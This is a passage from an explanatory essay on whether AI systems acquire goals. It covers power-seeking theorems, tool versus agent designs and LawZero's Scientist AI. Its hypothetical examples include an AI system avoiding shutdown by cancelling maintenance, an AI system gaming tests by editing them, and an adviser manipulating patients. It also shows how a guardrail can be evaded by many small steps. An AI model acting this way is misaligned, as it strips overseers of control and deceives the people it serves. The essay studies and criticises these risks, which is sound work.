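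Grace accepts Shah's logical point but argues that coherence still pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour. A system that pursues an outcome some of the time has a reason to drop habits that get in the way, if it can notice and change them. This could make a weakly goal-directed system more goal-directed, but it gives no reason to expect a system with no goal to acquire one.

### Avoiding exploitation without a utility function

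In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the link between exploitation and utility, which Shah's objection does not challenge. He points out that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not mention exploitation. The theorem connects four conditions with a utility function, but showing that capable agents will meet those conditions requires a separate argument.

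Thornley focuses on completeness, which rules out one of the two ways an agent can lack a preference between two options. An agent that is indifferent between two pots containing $10 each will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Completeness rules out this second case, which Thornley calls a preferential gap.

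No utility function can represent such a gap. If having no preference meant equal utility, we would need

u(egg) = u(album) and u(egg + $1) = u(album),

which makes the egg worth the same with or without the dollar. But the agent strictly prefers to have the dollar.

There is a money pump for agents like this too. The agent starts with the egg and $1. A trader offers the album in exchange for both, and the agent may accept, since it has no preference against the swap. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent may accept again, which leaves it with the egg but without the dollar.

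Nothing in the agent's preferences forces it to accept both trades. Thornley proposes a policy: if you have turned down some option, never choose anything that you strictly disprefer to it. Having given up the egg and the dollar, the agent refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley proves that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness. The policy also never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

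Defenders have replied that an agent that always refuses the egg at the second step has, in effect, acquired a preference for the album. If preferences are just patterns of choice, they argue, adopting this policy is the same as filling the gap in its preferences. However, the refusal depends on what happened earlier. If the same agent were offered the album or the egg without a previous trade, it might choose either. A utility function over whole histories can represent this pattern, unlike one over final possessions, but that kind of function also fits the twitching robot.

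Another defence uses the complete class theorem, which does concern exploitation, or more exactly dominated strategies, which are worse in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. It shows that a policy avoids being dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. Thornley notes that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. One defender proposed to justify these assumptions with money pumps. A trader could charge an agent with circular preferences a penny for each swap, and where an agent lacked a preference between two options, the trader could swap them in whichever direction completed a losing cycle. This works against an agent that accepts every trade it has no preference against, but Thornley's agent does not accept all such trades.

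A weaker claim may still hold. A participant in the debate suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences would behave as if it chose a utility function at random at the start of a game and then stuck to it. The agent would then have a kind of goal, though its preferences would not fully determine which one.

The philosopher Adam Bales, in his 2023 paper *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also rejects the simple argument that AI must act like an expected-utility maximiser to avoid exploitation. Advanced systems may still resemble maximisers, but the argument that they will has to rest on how people build and use them.

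### Competence and world models

The choice theorems start with an agent's preferences and construct a description that fits them. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead draw conclusions about an agent's knowledge from its success at tasks. They assume that the agent is competent but place no conditions on its preferences.

The agent acts in a world with a finite number of states. It can always see which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, written Pₛₛ′(a). A goal may be to reach a certain state, to reach several in order, or to complete either of two such sequences. The goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer.

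The agent receives a goal ψ and the history so far, and chooses an action. Richens and colleagues require that for every goal up to depth n,

P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves ψ).

This is called a regret bound. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would repair the machine or find the engineer 80 per cent of the time, this agent must do so at least 72 per cent of the time.

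The theorem is that anybody who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with a true probability of 0.7 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101 and about 0.02 when n is 1,001. An agent that can manage long sequences must therefore encode a good model of its world in its behaviour, even if it often fails. The bound is looser for rare events, relative to their true probability, so an imperfect agent may model them poorly.

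The model can be extracted by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. The agent must pull it ten times and can succeed in one of two ways: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The agent's actions reveal which of the two it is attempting. The test is then repeated as r rises from 0 to 10.

Suppose the door opens 70 per cent of the time. When r is 6, a perfect agent aims for more than six openings, which has a 65 per cent chance of happening. When r is 7, it aims for at most seven, which has a 62 per cent chance. An observer who doesn't know the 70 per cent figure can infer from the switch at 7 that the door opens between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. More pulls would narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise, but δ limits this effect.

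Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents violated the theorem's assumptions because each one failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results. If an agent has to open a door with one pull of either of two levers, it only has to identify the lever more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the levers work 90 and 20 per cent of the time or 51 and 50 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover any information about the transition probabilities from the behaviour of an agent that is optimal only for such one-step goals.

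All of this concerns knowledge, and the researchers supply every goal. The theorem covers an agent that will open the door as often or as rarely as possible, depending on which it is told to do. It does not establish what the agent would do if nobody gave it a goal, or whether it would do anything. Such an agent fits Christiano's description of a system that can give equally good advice about X and Y while wanting neither.

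Richens and colleagues claim only that the world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. They contrast their result with the older kind of theorem, which may assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that picks actions at random.

The result bears indirectly on implicit goals. An accurate world model can be used to find good plans for any well-defined objective, including ones nobody asked the agent to pursue. If training gave a capable agent a goal of its own, the agent would already have the knowledge to pursue it. The same knowledge could help people check an agent's plans, and Richens and colleagues suggest extracting it for that purpose.

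The earlier theorem covers only worlds that the agent can observe completely, which excludes almost every real job. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their surroundings. It also shows that the result holds for less general agents, because the proof needs only goals that combine two alternatives. In the extended theorem, agents still receive their goals from outside.

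Richens and colleagues point out that an older result, the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), is much weaker than its reputation. It is known for a similar claim, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. It proves only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state with a fixed action. That action could be the same for every state, and few people would call that a model.

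### Options and power

A goal is dangerous mainly if pursuing it involves taking control away from people. Omohundro and others had argued informally that pursuing most goals does. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the first formal theory of this tendency in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They assume that an agent fully observes a finite world and acts optimally for some reward function, which assigns a number to each state.

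Take an agent that must go left or right. If it goes left, it ends up in one final state and stays there. If it goes right, it can choose among three final states. The agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so the rewards along the way don't matter. We don't know its reward function, so we draw the reward of each state independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four final states is then equally likely to have the highest reward, and

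P(right is optimal) = P(max(R₂, R₃, R₄) > R₁) = 3/4.

With 99 final states on the right, the probability would be 99 per cent. If the single state on the left is shutdown, this looks like a tendency to avoid it, even though no one had to give the agent a desire to survive.

The result depends on the agent being far-sighted. If the agent cares only about the reward of the next state, left and right are equally likely to be optimal, because each leads to one next state. Neither this result nor the world-model theorem applies to short-sighted agents, so it is worth asking how much useful work they could do.

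Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure a state's power by the average reward, over many reward functions, that an optimal agent could get from it. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the final state on the left has a power of 1/2, while the junction on the right has a power of 3/4, the expected maximum of three draws. Going right therefore counts as seeking power. This definition doesn't imply that optimal agents seek power. In one of the paper's examples, the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

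Turner and colleagues also have a version that needs no probabilities. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. The 10 falls on the left in 6 of them and on the right in the other 18. Turner and colleagues are counting rearrangements like these when they claim that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

This way of counting is the theorem's weak point when we apply it to real systems, because developers don't choose rewards by shuffling numbers among states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage bad forms of power-seeking. Their reply is reasonable for many ordinary tasks, since a robot that has been switched off can't fetch coffee. But whether a particular reward is an exception depends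 on that reward and the task, so we can't settle it by counting rearrangements.

The count also depends on how we describe the world. Suppose we split the state on the left into three, according to whether the agent shuts down in the morning, afternoon or evening. If each gets its own independent reward, the probability that right is optimal falls from 3/4 to 1/2. A defender can answer that the time of shutdown rarely matters to anyone, while the differences among possible futures often do. I find that persuasive in most cases, but it is a judgement about which goals are likely, which the theorem doesn't establish.

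### Systems that are not optimal

Trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, therefore drop that assumption. They consider any procedure that takes a setting θ, such as a reward function, and chooses between a small set of outcomes A and a larger set B. Suppose that whenever a setting leads to A, at least n rearrangements of it lead to B, without counting any rearrangement twice. They call such a procedure retargetable from A to B, and they prove that across all the rearrangements of a setting,

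(number that favour B) ≥ n × (number that favour A).

Their example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the character can either die at once to a ghost or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. If death has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, an agent that maximises utility chooses death. If death's utility is swapped with that of either fruit, the agent chooses to survive. Every utility function that favours death has two such swaps, so the functions that favour survival outnumber those that favour death by at least two to one.

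A procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only for 1 also qualifies. So does one that ignores its setting and picks among the three outcomes at random, but one that always chooses death does not.

The random case shows that the result falls far short of proving that systems have goals. A random picker survives two times out of three, but it isn't trying to survive and wouldn't respond to a new threat. The theorem concerns which outcomes are common across settings, not whether a system steers towards them.

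Turner and Tadepalli use *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects treasure, to connect their result to usefulness. DQN, an early reinforcement-learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so changing its reward could not send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores well enough that changing the reward can change where the player ends up. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world.

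This seems to conflict with Christiano's view that retargetability is reassuring because users can change a model's target through the prompt. Both views can hold, depending on who chooses the setting. Even if most possible settings favour staying switched on, the person writing the prompt may reliably pick one that doesn't. But if the setting that matters is a training reward, there is still reason to worry, since the resulting goal may differ from the one the developer intended. Turner and Tadepalli list cases where their result is not concerning or does not apply, including an AI aligned with human interests and one that nobody can retarget.

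The philosopher Dmitri Gallow tested the broader claim in a 2024 paper, *Instrumental Divergence*, by asking what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He found that the agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. He did not find the bias towards gathering resources or self-improvement that others had predicted. He concluded that the biases he found give at best weak support to the view that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

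David Thorstad, also a philosopher, argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, from the same year, that there are five challenges to treating the leading theorems as evidence that AI will try to disempower humanity. One gap is that an agent can gain power, as the theorems define it, without taking anything from anyone, as Pac-Man does when he avoids a ghost. Turner and colleagues admit that they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense would tend to disempower others.

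## Can a system be useful if the goal stays with its user?

The theorems on world models describe an agent that can pursue a wide range of goals but has none until somebody supplies one. Several proposals for safe AI try to use this by putting the knowledge and calculation in the machine and leaving the goal with a person or in human-readable code. Each proposal has to specify exactly where the goal is, and each has weak points where a goal could still enter the machine.

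### Planners that only display their results

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known proposal of this kind in 2012. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, for assuming that any advanced AI would be an agent. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints this part of his critique. His example is Google Maps, which scores routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. Nothing in the program would lead it to trick the driver, because it doesn't maximise anything that depends on the driver's choice.

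Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise a quantity P, given data D. The tool then displays A, with its likely consequences and other high-scoring actions, while the agent carries out A. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can make the program display A instead of carrying it out. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this. For example, Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have listed its top answers with a score for each.

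The goal in this design is P, and the user can change it with every question. Christiano later observed that users similarly redirect a language model through its prompt. Karnofsky considered several ways the tool might become an agent. It might need more data and start collecting them itself. He answered that the tool takes D as fixed and can display a proposal for collecting more data if that would help. An AI might also have to rewrite its own code to become powerful. He answered that people could stop this process after a set number of rounds and would then have a better tool. He took more seriously the possibility that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power quickly, but he thought this called for security measures against reckless people.

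Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is a poor guide to stronger planners, because engineers already know how to search a road network. Nobody can check every possible plan for a hard problem. He noted that even for a Rubik's cube, it took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and about another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People had to do new mathematics and write new software to get these results. A planner better than humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, and the instruction "calculate which action maximises P" leaves out all of this work.

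He also argued that displaying a plan may be as hard as finding it. The chess computer Deep Blue could have justified a move only by printing a tree of billions of positions. If a planner has to select an explanation that people can follow, it needs a standard for good explanations, and an obvious one is how well the user's beliefs match reality after reading. But a program that searches for the message with the best effect on its reader is already choosing actions by their consequences. (Working out what the user meant by P raises a related problem, which was a dispute of its own in 2012.)

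This does not show that a route planner is an agent, or that a stronger planner must become one. Original research may need only goals within the calculation, like those of a program that searches for proofs. Programmers can also fix the display format in advance, perhaps as a table of predicted costs and side effects, and accept that users will find some plans hard to follow. But Yudkowsky's reply does show that Karnofsky's two steps are far from a design that somebody could build. A tool's safety depends on how the calculation works and on what standard, if any, is used to choose the words on the screen.

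### Services that people combine

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from what AI developers produce rather than from an imagined mind. He argues that they produce systems that perform tasks, and that general intelligence could be a growing collection of such services, including one that develops new services. He gives translation as an example of a service that could surpass any human and still be safe. A translation system can use very broad knowledge of the world without having any aim beyond the translation. In his view, agents are one kind of product, and AI progress doesn't depend on them.

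The goals stay with the people who commission and combine the services. Suppose a city wants a bridge. One service proposes designs, another estimates their costs, and a third tests them under load, while engineers decide what to do with the results. The service that estimates costs gains nothing if a particular bridge is built. Drexler argues that a system made up of rational agents need not, as a whole, maximise any utility function.

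He also maintains that a system can give excellent advice without trying to get people to accept it. A medical example makes the distinction clear. Suppose that treatment A cures 90 per cent of patients and treatment B cures 60 per cent, but A is unpleasant, and half of the patients who receive honest advice choose B. The overall cure rate is then 75 per cent. If the adviser exaggerates the dangers of B and 95 per cent of patients choose A, the rate rises to 88.5 per cent. An adviser that selects its message m to maximise

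Σₐ P(patient chooses a | m) × P(cure | a)

therefore has a reason to exaggerate, because its message changes the first factor. An adviser that only estimates P(cure | a) for each treatment has no such reason. Both need the same medical knowledge, so leaving out the manipulation costs nothing in accuracy.

The system could again have a goal of its own if someone automates the work of combining the services. If the city replaces its engineers with a program that orders designs, reads the test results and requests changes until a bridge is finished, the whole arrangement is an agent, although no single service has changed. Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding such agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study. He also warns that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons.

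Drexler's picture fits current technology only in part. A single language model now translates, writes code and plans, and often only the prompt keeps it to a narrow task. His argument allows a narrow service to have broad knowledge, but a boundary set by a prompt is much easier to cross than one built into separate products.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Tools and services are safe only if their components have no goals of their own, but training may give them some. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues designed the Scientist AI to avoid this. They published their first paper on it in 2025, and LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, has developed the idea since. The core of the design is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no preference about which come true.

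In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into a system's intelligence, its range of available actions, and its goal-directedness. They want to increase the intelligence and limit the other two. They count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A classifier that learns only to match its data has no such preference, but it gains one if its trainers give double weight to one of the answers. They accept that a language model that began as a pure predictor of text can easily acquire goals through reinforcement learning, through training to follow instructions, or from a scaffold.

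The design changes the training data so that the predictor does not take on the aims of the people who wrote it. LawZero wants to relabel most text as a record of who wrote what, and when. For example, the data would record that Ptolemy claimed the Sun goes round the Earth, which is true even though his claim is false. The predictor has to estimate whether each claim is true as part of explaining why people made it. If the internet filled up with assertions that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model might start to repeat them, but this predictor should only learn more about the people who write them.

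*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal argument. The predictor should approximate P(y | x, D), the probability of a statement y given the context x of the question and a fixed dataset D. Its training must be what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant, meaning that it never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Developers may not even choose between saved versions by checking which one's published forecasts turned out best, since this would favour a version that made its forecasts come true.

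They then ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor anyway. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind a filter that withholds risky answers, would raise the chance of some specified harm above a set limit. Their main theorem states that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

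Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to gradually harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000 errors.

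They say that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. Real errors would probably be far from independent. A predictor with one bad habit, such as underrating harms that build up slowly, could misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. The design requires plenty of practice on questions about safety, so training should penalise such a habit if those questions expose it. The theorem follows in a few lines from the definitions of C and R, so the argument depends on the reasons for thinking that both are small, and nobody can compute either directly. Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. This search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but it could not prove the claim.

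The design is also unfinished. The 2026 paper states what the relabelling of text must achieve but gives no complete method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agents that use the predictor as a component.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

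Even a system that only makes forecasts can change events, because people act on its forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing this year, and a respected system could publish that figure without changing it. If the system announced 99 per cent instead, depositors would rush to withdraw their money and raise the chance to 99 per cent, so either forecast would be accurate.

A common way to score a forecast is to take the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. Lower scores are better. The average scores are

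- 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for announcing 5 per cent
- 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for announcing 99 per cent.

The prediction that causes a panic scores better because the panic makes the future more predictable. If developers keep whichever version scores best after its predictions are published, they may end up with a system that causes bank runs, even though they asked only for accuracy.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed hiding a random sample of forecasts from everybody and scoring the system only on those. A hidden forecast can't cause a panic, so announcing 99 per cent would earn an average score of about 0.93, and the honest forecast of 5 per cent would score far better. But the system then learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its forecasts. That is fine for the bank, but less useful for predicting how many people will be in a flood zone when the warning will make many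 of them leave. The remedy also assumes that the forecasts don't affect one another. A published forecast about one bank could make a hidden forecast about another bank easier to get right.

LawZero's approach accounts for how a forecast can affect the event it predicts. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking the predictor, during training, how probable an event would be if its answer were q, for various values of q. The predictor then describes the effect of each possible answer without choosing one. They acknowledge that checking the accuracy of these hypothetical estimates is an open problem.

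In the bank's case, forecasts of 5 and 99 per cent would each be accurate once published, so something still has to choose between them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which studies forecasts with several self-consistent values, says the scaffold makes this choice in LawZero's design. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold choose the answer with less predicted harm, as long as people wrote the rule down in advance and can audit it. This would prevent the bank run, but the rule is also a preference about how the world turns out, so it puts a goal back into the system, although people can read it there.

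A predictor can make accurate forecasts and still steer what it predicts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the chance of moving up equals whatever probability the predictor announces, as long as this is between 25 and 75 per cent. Suppose the predictor announces 75 per cent whenever the number is below 5 and 25 per cent whenever it is above 5. Starting from 0, the number will reach 5 in ten steps on average and then stay close to it, and every forecast will be correct. Bengio and colleagues show that a predictor that treats up and down symmetrically around 0 cannot do this, although it could still hold the number near 0. Because a real predictor will make some lopsided errors, they require only the training process to be symmetric.

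### Where does the system end?

The scaffold can also reintroduce a goal on a much larger scale. A company that wants its website to stay online might write a scaffold that lists some possible actions every minute. The scaffold then uses a predictor to estimate how likely the site is to be online tomorrow after each action, and carries out the action with the highest estimate.

If we count only the predictor as the system, nothing in the system has the goal of keeping the website up. The predictor receives a question, returns a number, and keeps no memory between questions. It would give the same numbers to a saboteur who wanted the site to go down.

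The predictor and scaffold, treated as one system, restart crashed servers, redirect traffic when a data centre floods, and reverse faulty updates. The easiest way to predict what this system will do is to assume that it is trying to keep the site online. On Dennett's account, it therefore has that goal, which the company wrote down.

Suppose the engineers plan to switch the scaffold off overnight for maintenance. The predictor estimates that the site has a 97 per cent chance of being online tomorrow if the scaffold keeps running and a 90 per cent chance if it doesn't. If cancelling the maintenance is among the listed actions, it gets the highest score and the scaffold cancels it. The predictor reported its actual estimates and the scaffold followed its code, but the system as a whole avoided being switched off, which nobody had written down as an objective. This implicit goal belongs to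 neither part. It could not have arisen if the list had contained only commands for restarting servers, so it depends on the range of actions as well as the objective.

LawZero's design has a guardrail for such cases. Before allowing an action, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the action would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the harm is that people lose the ability to switch the system off. If cancelling the maintenance raises its probability from 0.1 to 90 per cent, the log-odds rise by about 9.1, and any sensible threshold would block the action. Smaller steps are harder to catch. With a threshold of 0.2, the guardrail would allow 50 actions that each raised the log-odds by 0.1. If these rises added up, the probability would go from 0.1 to about 13 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable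 steps could combine in this way, and they leave the safety of agents built on the predictor to future work.

Which boundary to use depends on the question. To forecast what will happen to the website or the maintenance, we need to draw the boundary around the whole system. To correct the system, it helps to know that the goal is in a line of the scaffold that an engineer can rewrite in a minute. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends the Scientist AI because it separates the goal from the predictor, and proposes adding partly independent checks to the predictor's own assessments. The benefit disappears if developers train the predictor on the results of the system's actions, because the network may then acquire a goal that rewriting the scaffold would not remove. Developers train most of today's language-model agents roughly this way.

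### Why developers build agents anyway

Even if a tool can be safe and useful, an agent may be more useful. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outperform tools because they don't have to wait for people and can choose their own data, computation and actions.

As AI gets faster, human review takes up a larger share of the time needed for a task. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes of computing and 5 minutes of human review. If faster machines cut the computing to 1 minute, review takes up five-sixths of the total time, and no further improvement in the AI can bring the task below 5 minutes. Gwern gives the example of a trading firm in which a human accounts for half the delay in each decision. However fast its software becomes, the firm can never trade more than twice as quickly. Reviewers may also stop improving the results. In chess played with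 the help of programs, human judgement used to improve play, but Gwern reports that from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

A less familiar argument is that choosing what to examine next can save data or computation. Suppose a chemist has 1,000 samples in order of strength and wants to find the weakest one that is toxic. If she has to choose all her tests in advance, she needs to test nearly every sample to be sure of finding it. But if she can use each result to choose the next test, she can start in the middle, discard half of the remaining samples each time, and finish after ten tests. Gwern collects many such examples, including the attention mechanisms that let a neural network concentrate on the relevant parts of its input. He also argues more generally that an agent can always behave like a tool by only communicating, so the best agent should be at least as good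 as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

These examples show less about goals than the word "agent" suggests. The rule of testing the middle sample is a fixed procedure that stops when it has an answer, and a network that attends to part of a sentence does nothing outside its own calculation. A tool in Karnofsky's sense can make choices like these, and he would even have allowed it a few safe, predetermined ways to collect data. Bengio and colleagues likewise permit searches and database queries that improve the answer to the current question. Their design does not learn from the results of acting in the world, which probably makes it less useful for work such as running a laboratory or negotiating a contract. Gwern's argument is therefore strong for tasks that consist of acting, but weaker for tasks that end in an answer.

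Developers' choices have so far gone the way Gwern expected. Bengio and his colleagues wrote in 2025 that the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on agents that could plan and act across almost all human tasks. In September 2026, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that training models to use software and complete tasks in the outside world was one of the main parts of how developers make the most advanced systems. Karnofsky had thought that tools should be our default picture of advanced AI, but they are not the default for these companies.

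This supports the claim that agents are attractive to build, but it doesn't show how much control people have given up. A coding assistant that asks for approval before every change and one that works unattended all night are both called agents, so even a precise count of the firms that use agents would leave that unknown. Drexler claimed that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions, and a company that leaves its programming to agents may still decide which products to make. A better test would measure what share of agents' actions people review in advance, and whether that share falls as the agents get faster. Gwern expects it to fall, although he accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the decline or stop it in places.

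A predictor without goals may not have to compete with agents. LawZero expects its system to serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents as well as a research tool, so demand for it could grow as agents spread. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) also announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in public funding from Canada and Germany, partly to pay for computing power. As a guardrail, though, the predictor would work inside larger systems that have goals, and the safety theorem does not yet cover those systems.

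## How does interpreting a request give a system a goal?

Any system that leaves the goal to the user has to turn the user's words into something it can act on. Suppose you ask a booking agent for the cheapest flight to Rome on Friday. It finds one for £40 that takes 19 hours with two changes, a direct one for £55 that leaves at 6 a.m., and a direct one for £70 that leaves at noon. The first is the one you asked for, but you would probably pay £15 more to avoid the changes, and you might pay another £15 to leave at noon. The agent needs a way to rank the flights, and your request provides only part of it.

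Whatever fills in the unstated parts of a request works as a goal. If the agent ranks direct flights first and the £55 one sells out while it is booking, it will look for another direct flight. Neither you nor a programmer mentioned direct flights, so this is an implicit goal, though a harmless one that you might welcome.

### The line of code that reads the user's mind

Karnofsky's proposal to limit AI to tools grew out of an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype. In the emails, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) agreed to publish, Karnofsky sketched his planner as a short program. It starts with this line:

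utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input());

The program then predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores the outcomes with this utility function and reports the best action. Karnofsky called the first line "just a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants". He thought only the prediction step needed to go beyond what people and computers could already do. When he asked Tallinn which step worried him, Tallinn named the same one.

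Tallinn had raised the problem of interpretation a few days earlier, when he warned that an ambiguous question to a powerful oracle might lead to disaster. Karnofsky answered that ambiguity is dangerous in an AI that brings about outcomes, but that his planner would only report. Tallinn wasn't sure that the two kinds of system were so distinct, because a system that only reports may still have what he called "implicit goals". His example was an oracle that maximises the probability that its answer is true.

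In 2012, Yudkowsky criticized the first line as one of four parts of the design that Karnofsky had named without explaining how they would work. He also doubted that programmers could patch the utility function by adding requirements in plain English. If they tell the system to make the user happy with the result, for example, it has a reason to persuade the user to take drugs. One reader of the debate thought the line already made Karnofsky's tool something like an agent, since the tool decides what you want without consulting you.

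Karnofsky's first line looks more achievable now than in 2012 because language models turn ordinary sentences into sensible plans, and their developers didn't have to solve the general problem of meaning to build them. But even human-quality interpretation is imperfect, and a new human assistant might also book the 19-hour flight. Karnofsky relied on the user to catch such mistakes by looking at the plan. An agent that buys the ticket itself removes this check, so a misreading leads to a bad purchase rather than just a bad suggestion.

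### Understanding without caring

Some critics of Yudkowsky argued that an AI would have to be badly confused to think "maximise human pleasure" means putting everyone on a drip of pleasure-giving drugs. A machine that confused, they said, could never become powerful enough to be dangerous. The writer Rob Bensinger replied in 2013 that the AI might understand perfectly what its makers meant but have no motivation to do it, just as a fraudster understands what his victims want and uses that knowledge against them.

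Bensinger argues that programmers must give the system a goal when they build it, before it is clever enough to understand them. If it later becomes clever, it will understand what they had in mind, but it will still judge its options by the standard they actually wrote. They can't fix this by telling it to adopt the right values once it understands them, because that instruction also has to be in the original code, in terms the early system can use.

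Learning human values therefore doesn't by itself give an AI the goal of acting on them. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard argues that people learn what others value by spending a long time with them, so machines much more intelligent than people should be able to do the same. He adds that human values are part of the world, so an accurate model of the world includes them. Bensinger can accept all of this, because an agent can use a model of human values to pursue any objective, just as it can use the world model it needs to be capable.

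Language models have changed the order of events, because they learn a great deal about what people mean before developers train them to follow instructions. Developers can therefore aim this later training at a concept the model already has, an option Bensinger's programmers lacked. This weakens his argument about timing, but his distinction survives, because developers reward what a model does and can't directly reward its reasons. A model that cares what users mean and one that cares only about looking helpful may earn the same reward. (How training chooses between them is a separate problem.)

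### Weighing the possible goals

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a machine should treat the user's goal as something it has to find out. In their model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game, a person and a machine share the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine learns about the reward from what the person does. Making a request is one of the things people do, so the machine can treat the request as evidence:

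P(goal | request) ∝ P(request | goal) × P(goal).

Here P(goal) is the probability of the goal before the person speaks, and P(request | goal) is the probability that somebody with that goal would choose these words. The machine then takes the action a with the highest expected value,

Σ P(goal | request) × V(a, goal),

where the sum runs over the possible goals and V(a, goal) measures how well the action serves each one.

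Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "make the tests pass". The figures here are invented. Before reading the request, the agent is 98 per cent sure that the programmer wants code that works, and puts a 2 per cent chance on the programmer wanting only that the tests pass, perhaps because the tests are out of date. Someone who wants working code would use these words 20 per cent of the time, and someone who wants only passing tests would use them 50 per cent of the time. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of using these words gives 0.196 for working code and 0.01 for passing tests only. The first is about 95 per cent of the total, so the agent should be about 95 per cent sure that the programmer wants working code.

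The agent can try to repair the code, which succeeds with probability 0.6, or edit the tests, which always makes them pass. An agent that takes the request literally compares 0.6 with 1.0 and edits the tests. An agent that is 95 per cent sure the user wants working code tries the repair instead. A successful repair satisfies both possible goals, so trying it has an expected value of 0.6, while editing the tests satisfies only the unlikely goal and has an expected value of 0.05. The two agents have the same skills and received the same request, but they judge success by different standards.

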